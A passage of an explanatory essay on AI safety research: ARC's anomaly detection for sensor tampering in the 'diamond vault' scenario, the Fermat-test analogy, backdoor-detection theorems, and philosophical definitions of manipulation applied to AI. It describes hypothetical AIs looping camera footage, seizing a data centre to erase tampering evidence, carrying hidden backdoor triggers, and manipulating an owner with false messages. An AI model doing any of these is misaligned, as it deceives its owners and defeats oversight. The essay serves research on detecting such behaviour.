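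Christiano replied that the patient should look healthy on camera for the normal reason but does not have to be healthy for the normal reason. Xu makes the same distinction for the vault, where the diamond should appear on camera because it is there but can be there for any reason. However, an explanation of a single camera's picture covers the whole chain of events, from the quiet night to the diamond to the light to the image, without identifying the diamond as the link that matters.

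A second sensor, such as a scale, might help the designer locate the diamond among the causes of the camera's reading, because the diamond is the latest cause the two sensors' readings share. ARC's proposed test applies to every part of the explanation that covers, say, 99.9% of the occasions in the trusted set when both sensors registered a diamond, and that also accounts for each sensor's reading separately in the new case. If any of these parts does not imply that both sensors register a diamond together, the detector flags the case.

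This sounds odd, since two readings plainly imply both readings, but Xu's example makes it clearer. A robber is coming, and a plan consists of flipping some of five levers for $1 each. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth switches on the camera's diamond signal, and the fifth the scale's. A search for the cheapest plan in which both sensors signal a diamond picks the last two levers, for $2, and the robber gets the diamond.

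False signals were rare in the trusted set. Suppose the diamond was present half the time and, when it was absent, each sensor independently gave a false signal one time in 1,000. Both would then give false signals together in one case in two million, or about one in a million of the cases where both registered a diamond. An explanation can leave out that combination and still cover far more than 99.9% of those cases. It can then explain the camera reading by the fourth lever and the scale reading by the fifth without explaining the two together, so the detector flags the plan. With the wall, explaining either reading requires the fact that the wall kept the diamond in place, and explaining the trusted set requires the rule that a diamond sets off both sensors. Together these imply the joint reading, so the detector doesn't flag the wall.

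The idea is clever but not fully worked out. ARC acknowledges that it is unclear what a correlation means in a single case, so Xu works with the joint reading instead. Filan also objected that if an AI is good at getting what it wants, "the AI wanted the sensors to show a diamond" seems to explain both readings at once. Xu answered that an explanation should go through the particular actions the AI took, but said he found this area confusing.

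Changes to the sensors are also a problem. Filan asked about an AI that makes the people watching the cameras healthier and more attentive, which is good for them but changes how the measurements work. Xu's fallback is to let people make such changes slowly. If they add a sixth camera, they leave it out of the detector until they have used the other five to collect a new trusted set. This would not work if someone replaced all the cameras at once.

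An AI that defends the sensors is even harder to classify. Suppose a robber tries to loop the tape and the vault's AI keeps the robber out of the camera system. The diamond is safe and causes the camera's image, but the camera works only because the AI protected it, which never happened in the trusted set. The closest case in ARC's article on gliders is a machine that clears debris from a glider's path so that the glider can reach B, which ARC classes as "hopefully a glider".

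Researchers at ARC have also considered a test based on the idea that unfinished tampering tends to leave contradictory evidence. The test deletes some of the AI's planned actions and runs the predictor again. If the plan was honest, the diamond might be lost, but the camera and the scale would both show it gone. A partly deleted tampering plan might instead leave a diamond on camera and nothing on the scale. However, deleting half of a plan to defend both sensors gives the same contradiction, because the robber corrupts whichever sensor is left undefended. An honest defender would therefore fail the test, while an AI that hired one person to do all the tampering might pass it, since deleting the hiring would leave both sensors alone.

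### Perfect copies

The normal-reason definition rejects perfect replicas, and people disagree about whether it should. ARC's main example is a request to put a strawberry on a plate. A strawberry's colour, seeds and flavour normally go together because it grew from a plant with a long line of strawberry ancestors. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field should count as real, but only if the detector allows for robots doing a job that people used to do. An atom-for-atom copy does not count, because its properties go together only because of a copying machine, which could have copied some and left out others. Even a berry from a plant grown from a synthesised strawberry genome does not count.

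The article's author first thought the verdict on atomic copies was a flaw, but later decided it was right. If he asked an AI to move him across town, he would not want it to kill him and put a perfect copy at the destination. A reader replied that this would be fine, since a person is a pattern of information.

The two sides agree about what happened but disagree about whether it is a good outcome, so better cameras would not settle the dispute. An heir who wants her grandmother's diamond back would reject a perfect replica, but a manufacturer who needs a diamond for a cutting tool would not care. Under the definition, the replica counts as tampering in both cases. That is probably the safer mistake, since it denies the manufacturer a useful option but deceives nobody. Rejecting the cloned plant is harder to defend, since most people would call its fruit a strawberry. The designer could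 add cloned plants to the trusted set, but the definition was meant to avoid the need to anticipate such cases.

### Making "explanation" precise

All of this assumes a precise notion of explanation, which ARC does not have. Proof is too demanding, since ARC does not expect anyone to prove that a complicated predictor will keep its diamonds in place. ARC hopes to formalise heuristic arguments, in which one first presumes that quantities are independent, then revises the estimate when someone points out a connection, as the scientists did with gliders. Christiano, Xu and Eric Neyman set out the problem in a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, is another candidate for a precise notion of explanation.

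Ramana Kumar, commenting on ARC's article, doubted that such an explanation would track diamonds. The predictor might use some alien concept that matches object permanence in every trusted case but differs from it in a new one, so π would still apply when the diamond is gone. Christiano replied that this did not look possible to him and asked for a concrete example. He added that the detector needs only one plausibly good part of the explanation to fail in the new case.

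Kumar also called the approach unfalsifiable, arguing that it in effect defines a model's knowledge that the diamond is gone as the failure of the usual explanation. Christiano answered that people could test a finished method on models where they know two mechanisms are at work, for instance because they planted one. This is a fair reply, but the full test won't be possible until someone formalises explanations and finds a way to produce them. Researchers' experiments on language models use simpler substitutes.

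ARC has since turned to more basic questions. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) tries to formalise, in a restricted setting, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics should have a reason behind it. For example, prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a sense, more common than those that leave 1, and mathematicians have a heuristic argument for why. If the principle holds for neural networks, every striking regularity in their outputs has a reason, though finding it may be very hard.

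Later in 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. Running a network on many random inputs gives an estimate of how often it forecasts a diamond but doesn't explain why. ARC wants to estimate this at least as well from the network's structure. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC reported mixed early results. On language models with one to four layers, methods that looked inside the model beat plain sampling, but sophisticated methods that did not look inside did better still. His team then moved to simpler networks with random weights.

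It succeeded there in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which used a technique called cumulant propagation. The first cumulants of a set of quantities are their averages, the second are their covariances, and the higher ones measure how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm computes the cumulants of each layer in turn, starting from those of the inputs. For a network of width *n* and a small enough error ε, it takes time proportional to *n*/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

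Wu and colleagues found that the advantage grew for rarer events, which is encouraging because tampering may be rare. However, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it contains no model of a vault and no normal reason to find. Their result shows that one kind of heuristic argument can be made exact and useful, but extending it to a trained predictor is a large step.

Mike Winer of ARC writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He says that he cannot begin to explain how it would work, that ARC has mostly paused work on it, and that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

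Christiano, who came back to lead ARC in 2026, still thinks explanations would help developers define what they want by the causes of what they observe. In *Returning to ARC*, he says ARC has not developed that idea much lately because the bottleneck is finding explanations at all. In the discussion below the post, he says ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the effort is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

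## Whether different causes of the same measurement can always be told apart

Even with a good explanation of why diamonds normally appear on camera, someone has to check whether a particular picture appeared for that reason, and the check must be quick enough to run on every plan. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) lists this check as the third of three challenges, after making "explanation" precise and finding the explanations. Christiano doubts that the check is always possible, because of an example from number theory.

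### A test that primes and a few other numbers pass

The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a number *n* is prime. It involves raising a random smaller number *a* to the power *n* and dividing the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a* (written *a*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *n*)), then *n* passes. Primes pass for every *a*, and most other numbers soon fail as more values of *a* are tried. For example, 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8, not 2, when divided by 15, so 15 isn't prime.

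A few composite numbers (numbers with smaller factors) pass for every *a*. These are the Carmichael numbers, and the smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. The reason goes back to Fermat's little theorem: if *p* is prime and does not divide *a*, then *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For the three factors of 561, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and all of these divide 560:

- *a*⁵⁶⁰ = (*a*²)²⁸⁰ ≡ 1 (mod 3)
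- *a*⁵⁶⁰ = (*a*¹⁰)⁵⁶ ≡ 1 (mod 11)
- *a*⁵⁶⁰ = (*a*¹⁶)³⁵ ≡ 1 (mod 17)

So *a*⁵⁶⁰ − 1 is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and therefore of 561. Multiplying by *a* gives *a*⁵⁶¹ ≡ *a* (mod 561) for every *a* that shares no factor with 561. The congruence also holds for the remaining values of *a*, because if 3 divides *a*, for example, then *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 3.

There are 78,498 primes below one million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so someone who tried the test on random numbers would probably conclude that it detects primes. But they can go wrong when they search for a prime with some further property. Suppose they want a prime between 500 and 600 that is one more than a multiple of 80. The only candidate is 561, which passes the test, so the search returns it even though it is a Carmichael number and not a prime.

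In Christiano's analogy, a number passing the primality test corresponds to the camera showing the diamond in place. A prime corresponds to the diamond really being in the room, and a Carmichael number corresponds to a looped tape. Even if very few random plans would loop the tape, a search for plans that produce good footage may still find one that does.

### Exposing 561

A slightly longer procedure, the Miller–Rabin test, correctly identifies 561 as composite. If *n* is prime, the only positive numbers below *n* whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. This is because *x*² − 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. The test therefore takes a power that leaves a remainder of 1 and checks whether its square root leaves a remainder of 1 or *n* − 1.

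For *n* = 561 and *a* = 2, dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing its square root, 2¹⁴⁰, leaves 67. Indeed, 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 67² ≡ 1 (mod 561). If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 would square to 1, so 561 is composite. The calculation also gives its factors, since 66 × 68 = 8 × 561, and 561 shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68. For any odd composite number, the test detects that it is composite with probability at least 3/4 for a random *a*, so a few repeats are enough.

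So there is a fast way to tell primes from Carmichael numbers, but it relies on a fact about square roots that the Fermat test does not use, and studying the Fermat test more closely would not obviously reveal that fact. Mathematicians knew Fermat's theorem for centuries before they found fast tests without such exceptions in the 1970s. If training produced a predictor that resembled the Fermat test, nobody knows a general way to turn it into something like Miller–Rabin. Christiano has some hope that a short hint would be enough, such as which parts of the original test to vary at random.

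### Two versions of the question

Suppose a computation *f* returns 1 when it predicts that a diamond will appear on camera, and two different mechanisms can make it return 1. The first question is whether a fast procedure exists that can identify which mechanism was at work on a given input. The second is whether anyone could find that procedure, given *f* and an explanation of how it normally works. For the Fermat test, such a procedure exists, but whether it could be found this way is unknown.

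In 2022, Christiano knew of no clear case in which different mechanisms could not be distinguished. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The claim would cover every computation, including all of number theory, and counterexamples are hard to look for when nobody has defined a "different mechanism".

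Even 561 is a debatable example of a number that passes the Fermat test by a different mechanism than primes do. A number *n* passes the test for every *a* exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each of its prime factors *p*. A prime *n* meets this condition trivially, since its only prime factor is *n* itself. If we take this condition as the explanation, 561 and the primes pass by the same mechanism. Christiano mentions this as a possible way to resolve such cases, but it would help only if tampering still counted as a different mechanism.

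If some kinds of tampering are indistinguishable from success, most proposals for detecting them fail together. The predictor would forecast looped footage without any internal sign that the footage is looped. A reporter could not learn to answer honestly, however well developers designed its training, because no fast procedure for answering would exist. Probes would find nothing for the same reason. Debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, would also fail if the best way to plan still relied on the opaque predictor. The owner would lose the diamond even if the AI could be said not to know it was tampering, and Christiano argues against using a word as vague as "know" to excuse the failure.

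### Ways round the problem, and doubts about the analogy

One possible solution is to make the sensors so hard to fool that protecting the diamond is easier. The people judging the record could then reject any plan whose record might be the product of tampering, without having to establish that tampering occurred. They could also ask other AI systems to look for anything odd. Christiano thinks this makes the approach more plausible, but he still does not want to rely on it, partly because it depends on what counts as a "reading" for the predictor. If a reading is whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, an AI that seized the data centre could erase the evidence of tampering afterwards.

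A more modest version hardens the sensors only enough that nobody could fool them by accident. Tampering would then require a planner that aims for it, and that planner might have to represent how tampering differs from success, even if the predictor does not. But a planner might find plans whose results look good while understanding them no better than the predictor does. Christiano's remaining suggestion is to define what it means for an AI to know what is going on, and then monitor whether it does, for instance by measuring how hard it is to get correct answers about the room.

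The analogy between cameras and primes is also doubtful. Primality gives a model few intermediate steps to represent, whereas a theft has many, such as somebody opening a door, lifting the diamond and leaving an empty pedestal. A predictor that simulates those steps must at some point compute where the diamond is. Christiano himself says that a predictor that behaved like the Fermat test would be extremely weird, since it would have only a weak understanding of what it was predicting. A commenter on his article suggested that it might be provably impossible for a capable model of the world to work this way. That seems likely for a predictor that simulates events in detail, but less likely for one that relies on many shortcuts, as trained networks may.

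The same commenter first argued that the problem was just missing data, because a model that had never seen a Carmichael number could not be expected to recognise one. Christiano answered that the model doesn't need to recognise one, because it can run the Fermat test on one number after another until one passes, as in the search that returned 561.

### What an attacker can hide

Some theorems bear on a cleaner version of the question, in which an attacker deliberately plants the second mechanism. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025), study backdoors, which are changes to a model that make it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. (Researchers also plant backdoors in language models to test detectors.) They define a game:

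1. The attacker chooses a function *f* that outputs 0 or 1, from some known class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input *x*\* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function *f*\* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on *x*\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's entire description and must work out which case it is.

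The attacker has to commit to *f* before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, in a class of functions that each output 1 on exactly one input, the attacker could choose an *f* that outputs 1 on the trigger and an *f*\* that outputs 1 somewhere else. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would almost always see an ordinary function and an input on which it outputs 0.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, its chance of winning depends on how flexible the class is. The VC dimension *d* measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15*d*ε. No defender can guarantee more than 1 − ½(*d* − 1)ε, or one half if that is larger, since guessing wins half the time. With *d* = 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), the best guarantee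 is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If the backdoor may change one input in a thousand, no defender can guarantee more than 50.05%.

In the winning strategy, the defender learns a new function from a small random sample of the suspect function's outputs, uses it to predict the answer on the input in question, and compares that prediction with the suspect function's output. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. This works without looking for the backdoor because a small sample usually misses the few inputs that the attacker changed, so the new function tends to behave like the original function.

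This can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a class of functions has a fast defence whenever it has a fast learning algorithm, but that some classes are easy to defend and hard to learn. Their proof of the second claim uses random functions, any two of which differ on about half their inputs, so the attacker has no valid *f*\*. The proof does not point to a useful detector.

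Their result on decision trees is closer to what ARC hoped for. A decision tree checks the input's bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A fraction 2⁻ᵏ of uniformly random inputs reach a given leaf that depends on *k* different bits. If a backdoor changes very few inputs, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one, and a random trigger rarely reaches one in the original. The defender therefore rejects any input that reaches too deep a leaf. For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a target of 99%, the defender rejects inputs whose path depends on 17 or more bits, and this works if the backdoor changes fewer than one input in ten billion.

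This defence takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. The paper calls it mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer without running it on other inputs. Similar defences may be hard to build for other classes of functions. For logical formulas, one might check each gate (each "and" or "or") for unusual combinations of values. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that this check would miss. The formula gives the wrong answer on exactly one input, but every gate receives each combination of values with probability at least 1/8 on a random input.

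### Scrambled programs

No fast defender can do meaningfully better than guess for circuits of polynomial size, a class broad enough to include any reasonably fast program. This theorem relies on two cryptographic assumptions, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so that, if two of them behave identically, no fast procedure can tell which one a scrambled version came from.

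To build *f*, the attacker takes a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, and scrambles it. To build *f*\*, the attacker takes a "punctured" key, which computes the function everywhere except on the trigger, then hard-codes the wrong answer for the trigger and scrambles the result. A third version, with the right answer hard-coded instead, behaves exactly like *f*, so the defender cannot tell those two apart once they are scrambled. The defender also cannot detect the change from the right answer to the wrong one, because without the full key the right answer looks like a coin flip.

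A defender with unlimited time would catch this backdoor, since it changes only one input. A fast program that compares each input with *x*\* would also catch it, but nobody can quickly find that program by reading the scrambled code. By the theorem, then, the answer to the second question above is no, at least for a defender who has only the finished program.

Christiano had already accepted this in 2022. He hopes instead for a method that also receives a hint that is no harder to learn than the model. In the theorem, the full key would serve as the hint, because a defender who had it could compute the correct answer and compare.

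The best-known support for the second assumption is *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, in which Jain, Lin and Sahai build an obfuscator by assuming that four problems resist even attacks that take subexponential time. One of these is Learning With Errors, which is roughly the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. A quasi-polynomial algorithm for Learning With Errors, for example, would remove this support, but it would not prove that obfuscation is impossible. Winer writes in his 2026 article for the Alignment Research Center that most cryptographers believe obfuscation exists.

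Nobody is deliberately scrambling the vault's predictor, so the theorem does not show that looped footage is undetectable. However, if its assumptions hold, it rules out a fast detector that works on every program. The positive results don't apply directly either. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in AIs that behave well in training and badly elsewhere, and they point out that such an AI's triggers need not be random. They also find it unsatisfying to use learning to defend against something that learning produced.

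Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game because they can watch the model being trained. ARC now plans to record each new structure as training adds it to the network, because recovering those structures from the finished weights may be infeasible. This requires access from the start of training, so a company that only adjusts a base model it trained years earlier won't have the record.

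### A former member's objections

David Matolcsi worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he came to doubt that its plans could work. ARC recommends his three posts on the subject to its readers. He put the ambitious plan's chance of success at about zero, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

The main worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is where explanations should stop. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing inside the model explains this further. But if a method may accept such regularities without explanation, it might also accept "the model behaves well when people ask it to", which could hide deception. A method that tries to explain everything could instead waste effort. If a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, the method might try to rediscover the law of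 gravity that explains both, which the model may never have worked out.

Matolcsi shares Filan's worry about explanations that appeal to what an AI wants. He adds that a method cannot simply exclude them, because people rely on the same reasoning when they expect a shop's staff to have stocked the shelves.

Matolcsi also doubts that anyone could tell normal from abnormal mechanisms in practice. ARC sometimes simplifies the problem by assuming a slow, trusted model, so that an anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the trusted one's. Matolcsi responds that a strong chess program and an exhaustive search through all possible games will often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the program's activations to parts of the search. Without a trusted model, he expected false alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while his colleagues thought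 it would take something more outlandish to cause one. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls that outsiders usually took only minutes to reach questions he could not answer, including what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour.

An ARC researcher replied that false alarms and unexplained regularities were among the objections that worried him most. He argued that a formal theory of such arguments would probably be useful even if the larger plan changed. After further discussion, he agreed that any realistic application would face the problem of regularities in data.

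In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder answer, saying that ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely computation and to accept only facts about the data without explanation. For example, researchers should be able to work out from a chess model's weights how much losing the queen hurts its chances against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out games. The method would select simple facts about the data over complicated ones. "Obama" following "Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method would have to derive good behaviour from simpler facts.

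This addresses the worry about where explanations stop, although it makes the plan more ambitious and ARC has not yet tested it on trained networks. It does much less to address the chess and drill objections, which concern how a detector would use an explanation. ARC has mostly set aside work on that question.

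## Defining manipulation by the means of influence

Most of the definitions so far concern cameras, files and predictors. The vault's AI can also influence the owner directly, as with the message that the diamond is out for cleaning. Most people would call the message manipulation if it were false, but a true message would tell the owner what they need to know and change their beliefs just as much. A definition of manipulation therefore can't rely on how much a person's beliefs change, and philosophers have mostly looked at the means of influence instead.

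The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, starts with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and does not want to force her. He can still charm her, exaggerate the benefits of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement, or threaten to sulk. People commonly call all these tactics manipulation. None of them is rational persuasion or coercion, but it is hard to name anything else they share.

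### Bypassing reason

One proposal defines manipulation as changing what people do without engaging their reasoning. Taken literally, this definition misses most of what people call manipulation. It would cover subliminal advertising if that worked as well as people imagine, but it doesn't cover Irving's tactics, because Tonya can think about her guilt or his sulking while she decides.

A looser version counts any influence that brings something non-rational into a person's reasoning as manipulation. This covers guilt trips, but also graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and dressing up for a job interview, since one smart outfit reveals little about how someone will work. Emotions are plausibly part of good reasoning when they suit the situation, but then we have to decide which appeals to emotion are suitable, which is close to the original question of which influences are manipulative.

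An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes an example from Moti Gorin that creates the opposite difficulty. James will inherit a fortune if Jacques dies. James knows that Jacques believes life would be meaningless without God, so he gives Jacques what he considers sound arguments that God does not exist. Jacques follows the arguments, accepts the conclusion and kills himself, as James had hoped. If James manipulated Jacques, then manipulation does not have to bypass reason, because James's plan depended on Jacques reasoning well.

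Several philosophers now argue that manipulation interferes with reasoning without bypassing it. For Massimo Renzo, manipulators intentionally exploit people's ability to respond to reasons so that they respond badly, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. This definition handles guilt trips better than the bypassing view does, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it leaves open which reasons count. Jacques responded well to the reasons he believed he had, but he may also have had excellent reasons to live that he did not recognise, so Renzo's definition could classify the case either way.

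### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 Noggle proposed that manipulation is a broad kind of trickery. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these standards. This account fits Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parent ends up with no false belief and no obviously unsuitable emotion.

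Defenders of the trickery view also disagree about whose standards apply. Suppose the vault's AI wrongly concludes that a gang is nearby and frightens the owner into staying at home. The fear is appropriate by the AI's standards, so some philosophers would say that the AI made an honest mistake. Others would say that it manipulated the owner.

Nagging is easier to explain if manipulation is a kind of pressure, stronger than persuasion but weaker than coercion. In a 1986 example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, still unconvinced, takes it to stay on good terms with her. The pressure view covers this case but not Iago's manipulation of Othello, which relies on deception. Most of the view's supporters accept this and claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

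The obvious fix is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow proposed roughly this in 1978, defining it as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This covers many more cases, but it does not explain why people use one word for two such different things. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that both cause a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure makes people act against their own better judgement. The parent who is nagged into buying a phone knows that it is a bad idea and gives in anyway. However, another parent facing the same nagging might calmly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, and would then be making no mistake.

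Shlomo Cohen, also in a 2025 book, argues that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. He thinks influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles operating a person like a machine. Exploiting someone's weaknesses, hiding the method and causing unwanted effects all increase the resemblance, but there is no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests a more practical approach, which is to name the particular feature that prompted a complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. This is promising for monitoring AI systems, because a monitor could look for one feature, such as false statements to the owner, before philosophers agree on a full definition.

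### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most influential definition in discussions of technology. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision.

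This definition separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A persuader offers reasons openly, and a robber with a gun is open about what he wants. Deception counts as one kind of manipulation, because a planted false belief is a hidden influence. The definition also makes some nudges manipulative and others not, where a nudge is a change to how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any options. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it is in plain view and helps people think. Placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is manipulative, because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice. Susser and colleagues add that the arrangement may still be justified.

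The difficulty is that people often notice when they are being manipulated. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, collects several examples. In one, from Barnhill, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. His tactic is obvious, but she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, from Gorin, a man is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He openly tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of drunkenness, and eventually she does. Klenk also imagines a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

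The advertising case is debatable because advertisements can prompt people to reconsider a decision for good reasons. The alcoholic's case is much stronger. Susser et al. suspect that open guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at hidden ones, but the alcoholic's colleague never tried to hide anything.

Klenk also objects, independently of these examples, that if manipulation has to be hidden, whether it occurs depends on the target. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by appealing to a customer's pride. Under this definition, he has not manipulated the customer if the customer happens to notice, even though he behaves the same way in either case. The definition might even suggest that victims are partly at fault for not paying attention, and that governments should educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

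Susser and colleagues can answer part of this. They say that trying to be covert is central to manipulation, but that strictly speaking it succeeds only if the target is unaware. On that reading, the salesman attempted manipulation in both cases and succeeded in one. Klenk thinks this gives up too much of the original view. The distinction seems reasonable, but it is awkward to apply to AI systems. A chatbot might send the same message to a million people, and only some would see through it. We could not tell from a record of its messages whom it had manipulated, and we could tell that it had attempted manipulation only if the record also revealed what the chatbot was trying to hide.

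Klenk's alternative is that manipulation is careless influence. It has two conditions:

- The manipulator aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- The manipulator disregards whether the method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The father, the salesman and the colleague all count as manipulators under this definition, whether or not anyone notices. So do parents who distract a toddler instead of explaining why it is time to leave. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. The definition also fits a chatbot rewarded in training for winning approval. Such training reinforces whatever wording people like, whether or not it shows them a good reason, so a chatbot could easily learn to be careless in this sense without becoming malicious.

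### Whether a machine needs intentions

Most of these accounts assume that the manipulator has some purpose. Susser and colleagues require intentional influence, Noggle's 1996 definition requires an attempt, and Renzo's requires intentional interference. The literal version of bypassing reason does not require a purpose, since a flickering screen could bypass someone's reasoning by accident. Pressure can also be unplanned, though some defenders of the pressure account describe it as deliberate and calculated. Klenk requires an aim, but not an intention to mislead or an awareness of being careless.

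Human cases suggest that the stricter requirements are too strong. In Kate Manne's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty. This seems manipulative even though Joan doesn't consciously intend to cause guilt. Small children also manipulate their parents without elaborate plans. Marcia Baron concludes that manipulators need only aim to get what they want and be reckless about how they get it.

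A definition of manipulation that leaves out intentions could apply to any recommendation algorithm. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives a counterexample to the simplest such definition. Another person triggers Daniel's sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. This influence bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but the person has not manipulated him. The article still expresses hope that the intention-free view can be revised to cover algorithms and exclude cases like Daniel's.

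Baron's requirement looks like the most workable of these for AI. Researchers can test whether a language model reliably steers people toward a result and whether it changes tactics when the first ones fail, even if they never agree on whether it has intentions in the human sense.

### Four criteria for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues try to make such questions measurable. They are interested in systems that manipulate people even though their designers didn't want them to. They sort existing definitions of manipulation by incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

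Researchers can check for incentives to manipulate by looking for the instrumental control incentives described earlier, with a person in place of the camera. But these depend only on what the system's objective rewards, and a language model might learn to manipulate by imitating characters in novels, even if manipulation gains it nothing. The diagram is also harder to draw for a person than for a camera, because someone has to decide where a person's beliefs end and their preferences begin, and the system may not divide up the world the same way.

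Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. One definition they consider, from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, counts an action as intended if the system took it, had an alternative, and expected no alternative to do better. Applying this definition requires knowing what the system expects and values, which is often hidden inside a neural network. Another approach is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. For example, testers could simulate an owner who stops reading the vault AI's messages. If the AI switches to phone calls that have the same effect on the owner's beliefs, it probably intended that effect.

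Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people, but they may be wrong, and asking whether a system changed their behaviour may lead them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, perhaps by having them predict what it will do. Carroll and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether people would have to be unaware of how the system chooses, how developers trained it, or that a system is operating at all.

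Researchers usually measure harm by asking whether the person would have been better off without the influence. This raises the same disputes as choosing a default for the news recommender described earlier. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. This approach relies less on researchers' values but still requires value judgements, since there may be some wishes that a company should not satisfy.

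Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition of manipulation, but they test one that leaves out intent and covers any covert, harmful behaviour that the system had an incentive to perform. Its weakness is that it includes accidents. During training, systems often try random actions, and if one happens to be covert, harmful and rewarding, it counts as manipulation even if the system never repeats it. Requiring intent would exclude such accidents, but researchers do not agree on how to measure intent or how much of it to require.

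Using incentive as a criterion for manipulation also causes problems. A system can have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, perhaps because its training was too short. A system with random weights could also, by extraordinary luck, produce highly manipulative messages without any incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues still think incentives are worth studying, because they expect training incentives to cause a large share of the manipulation that systems learn, and developers can change those incentives.

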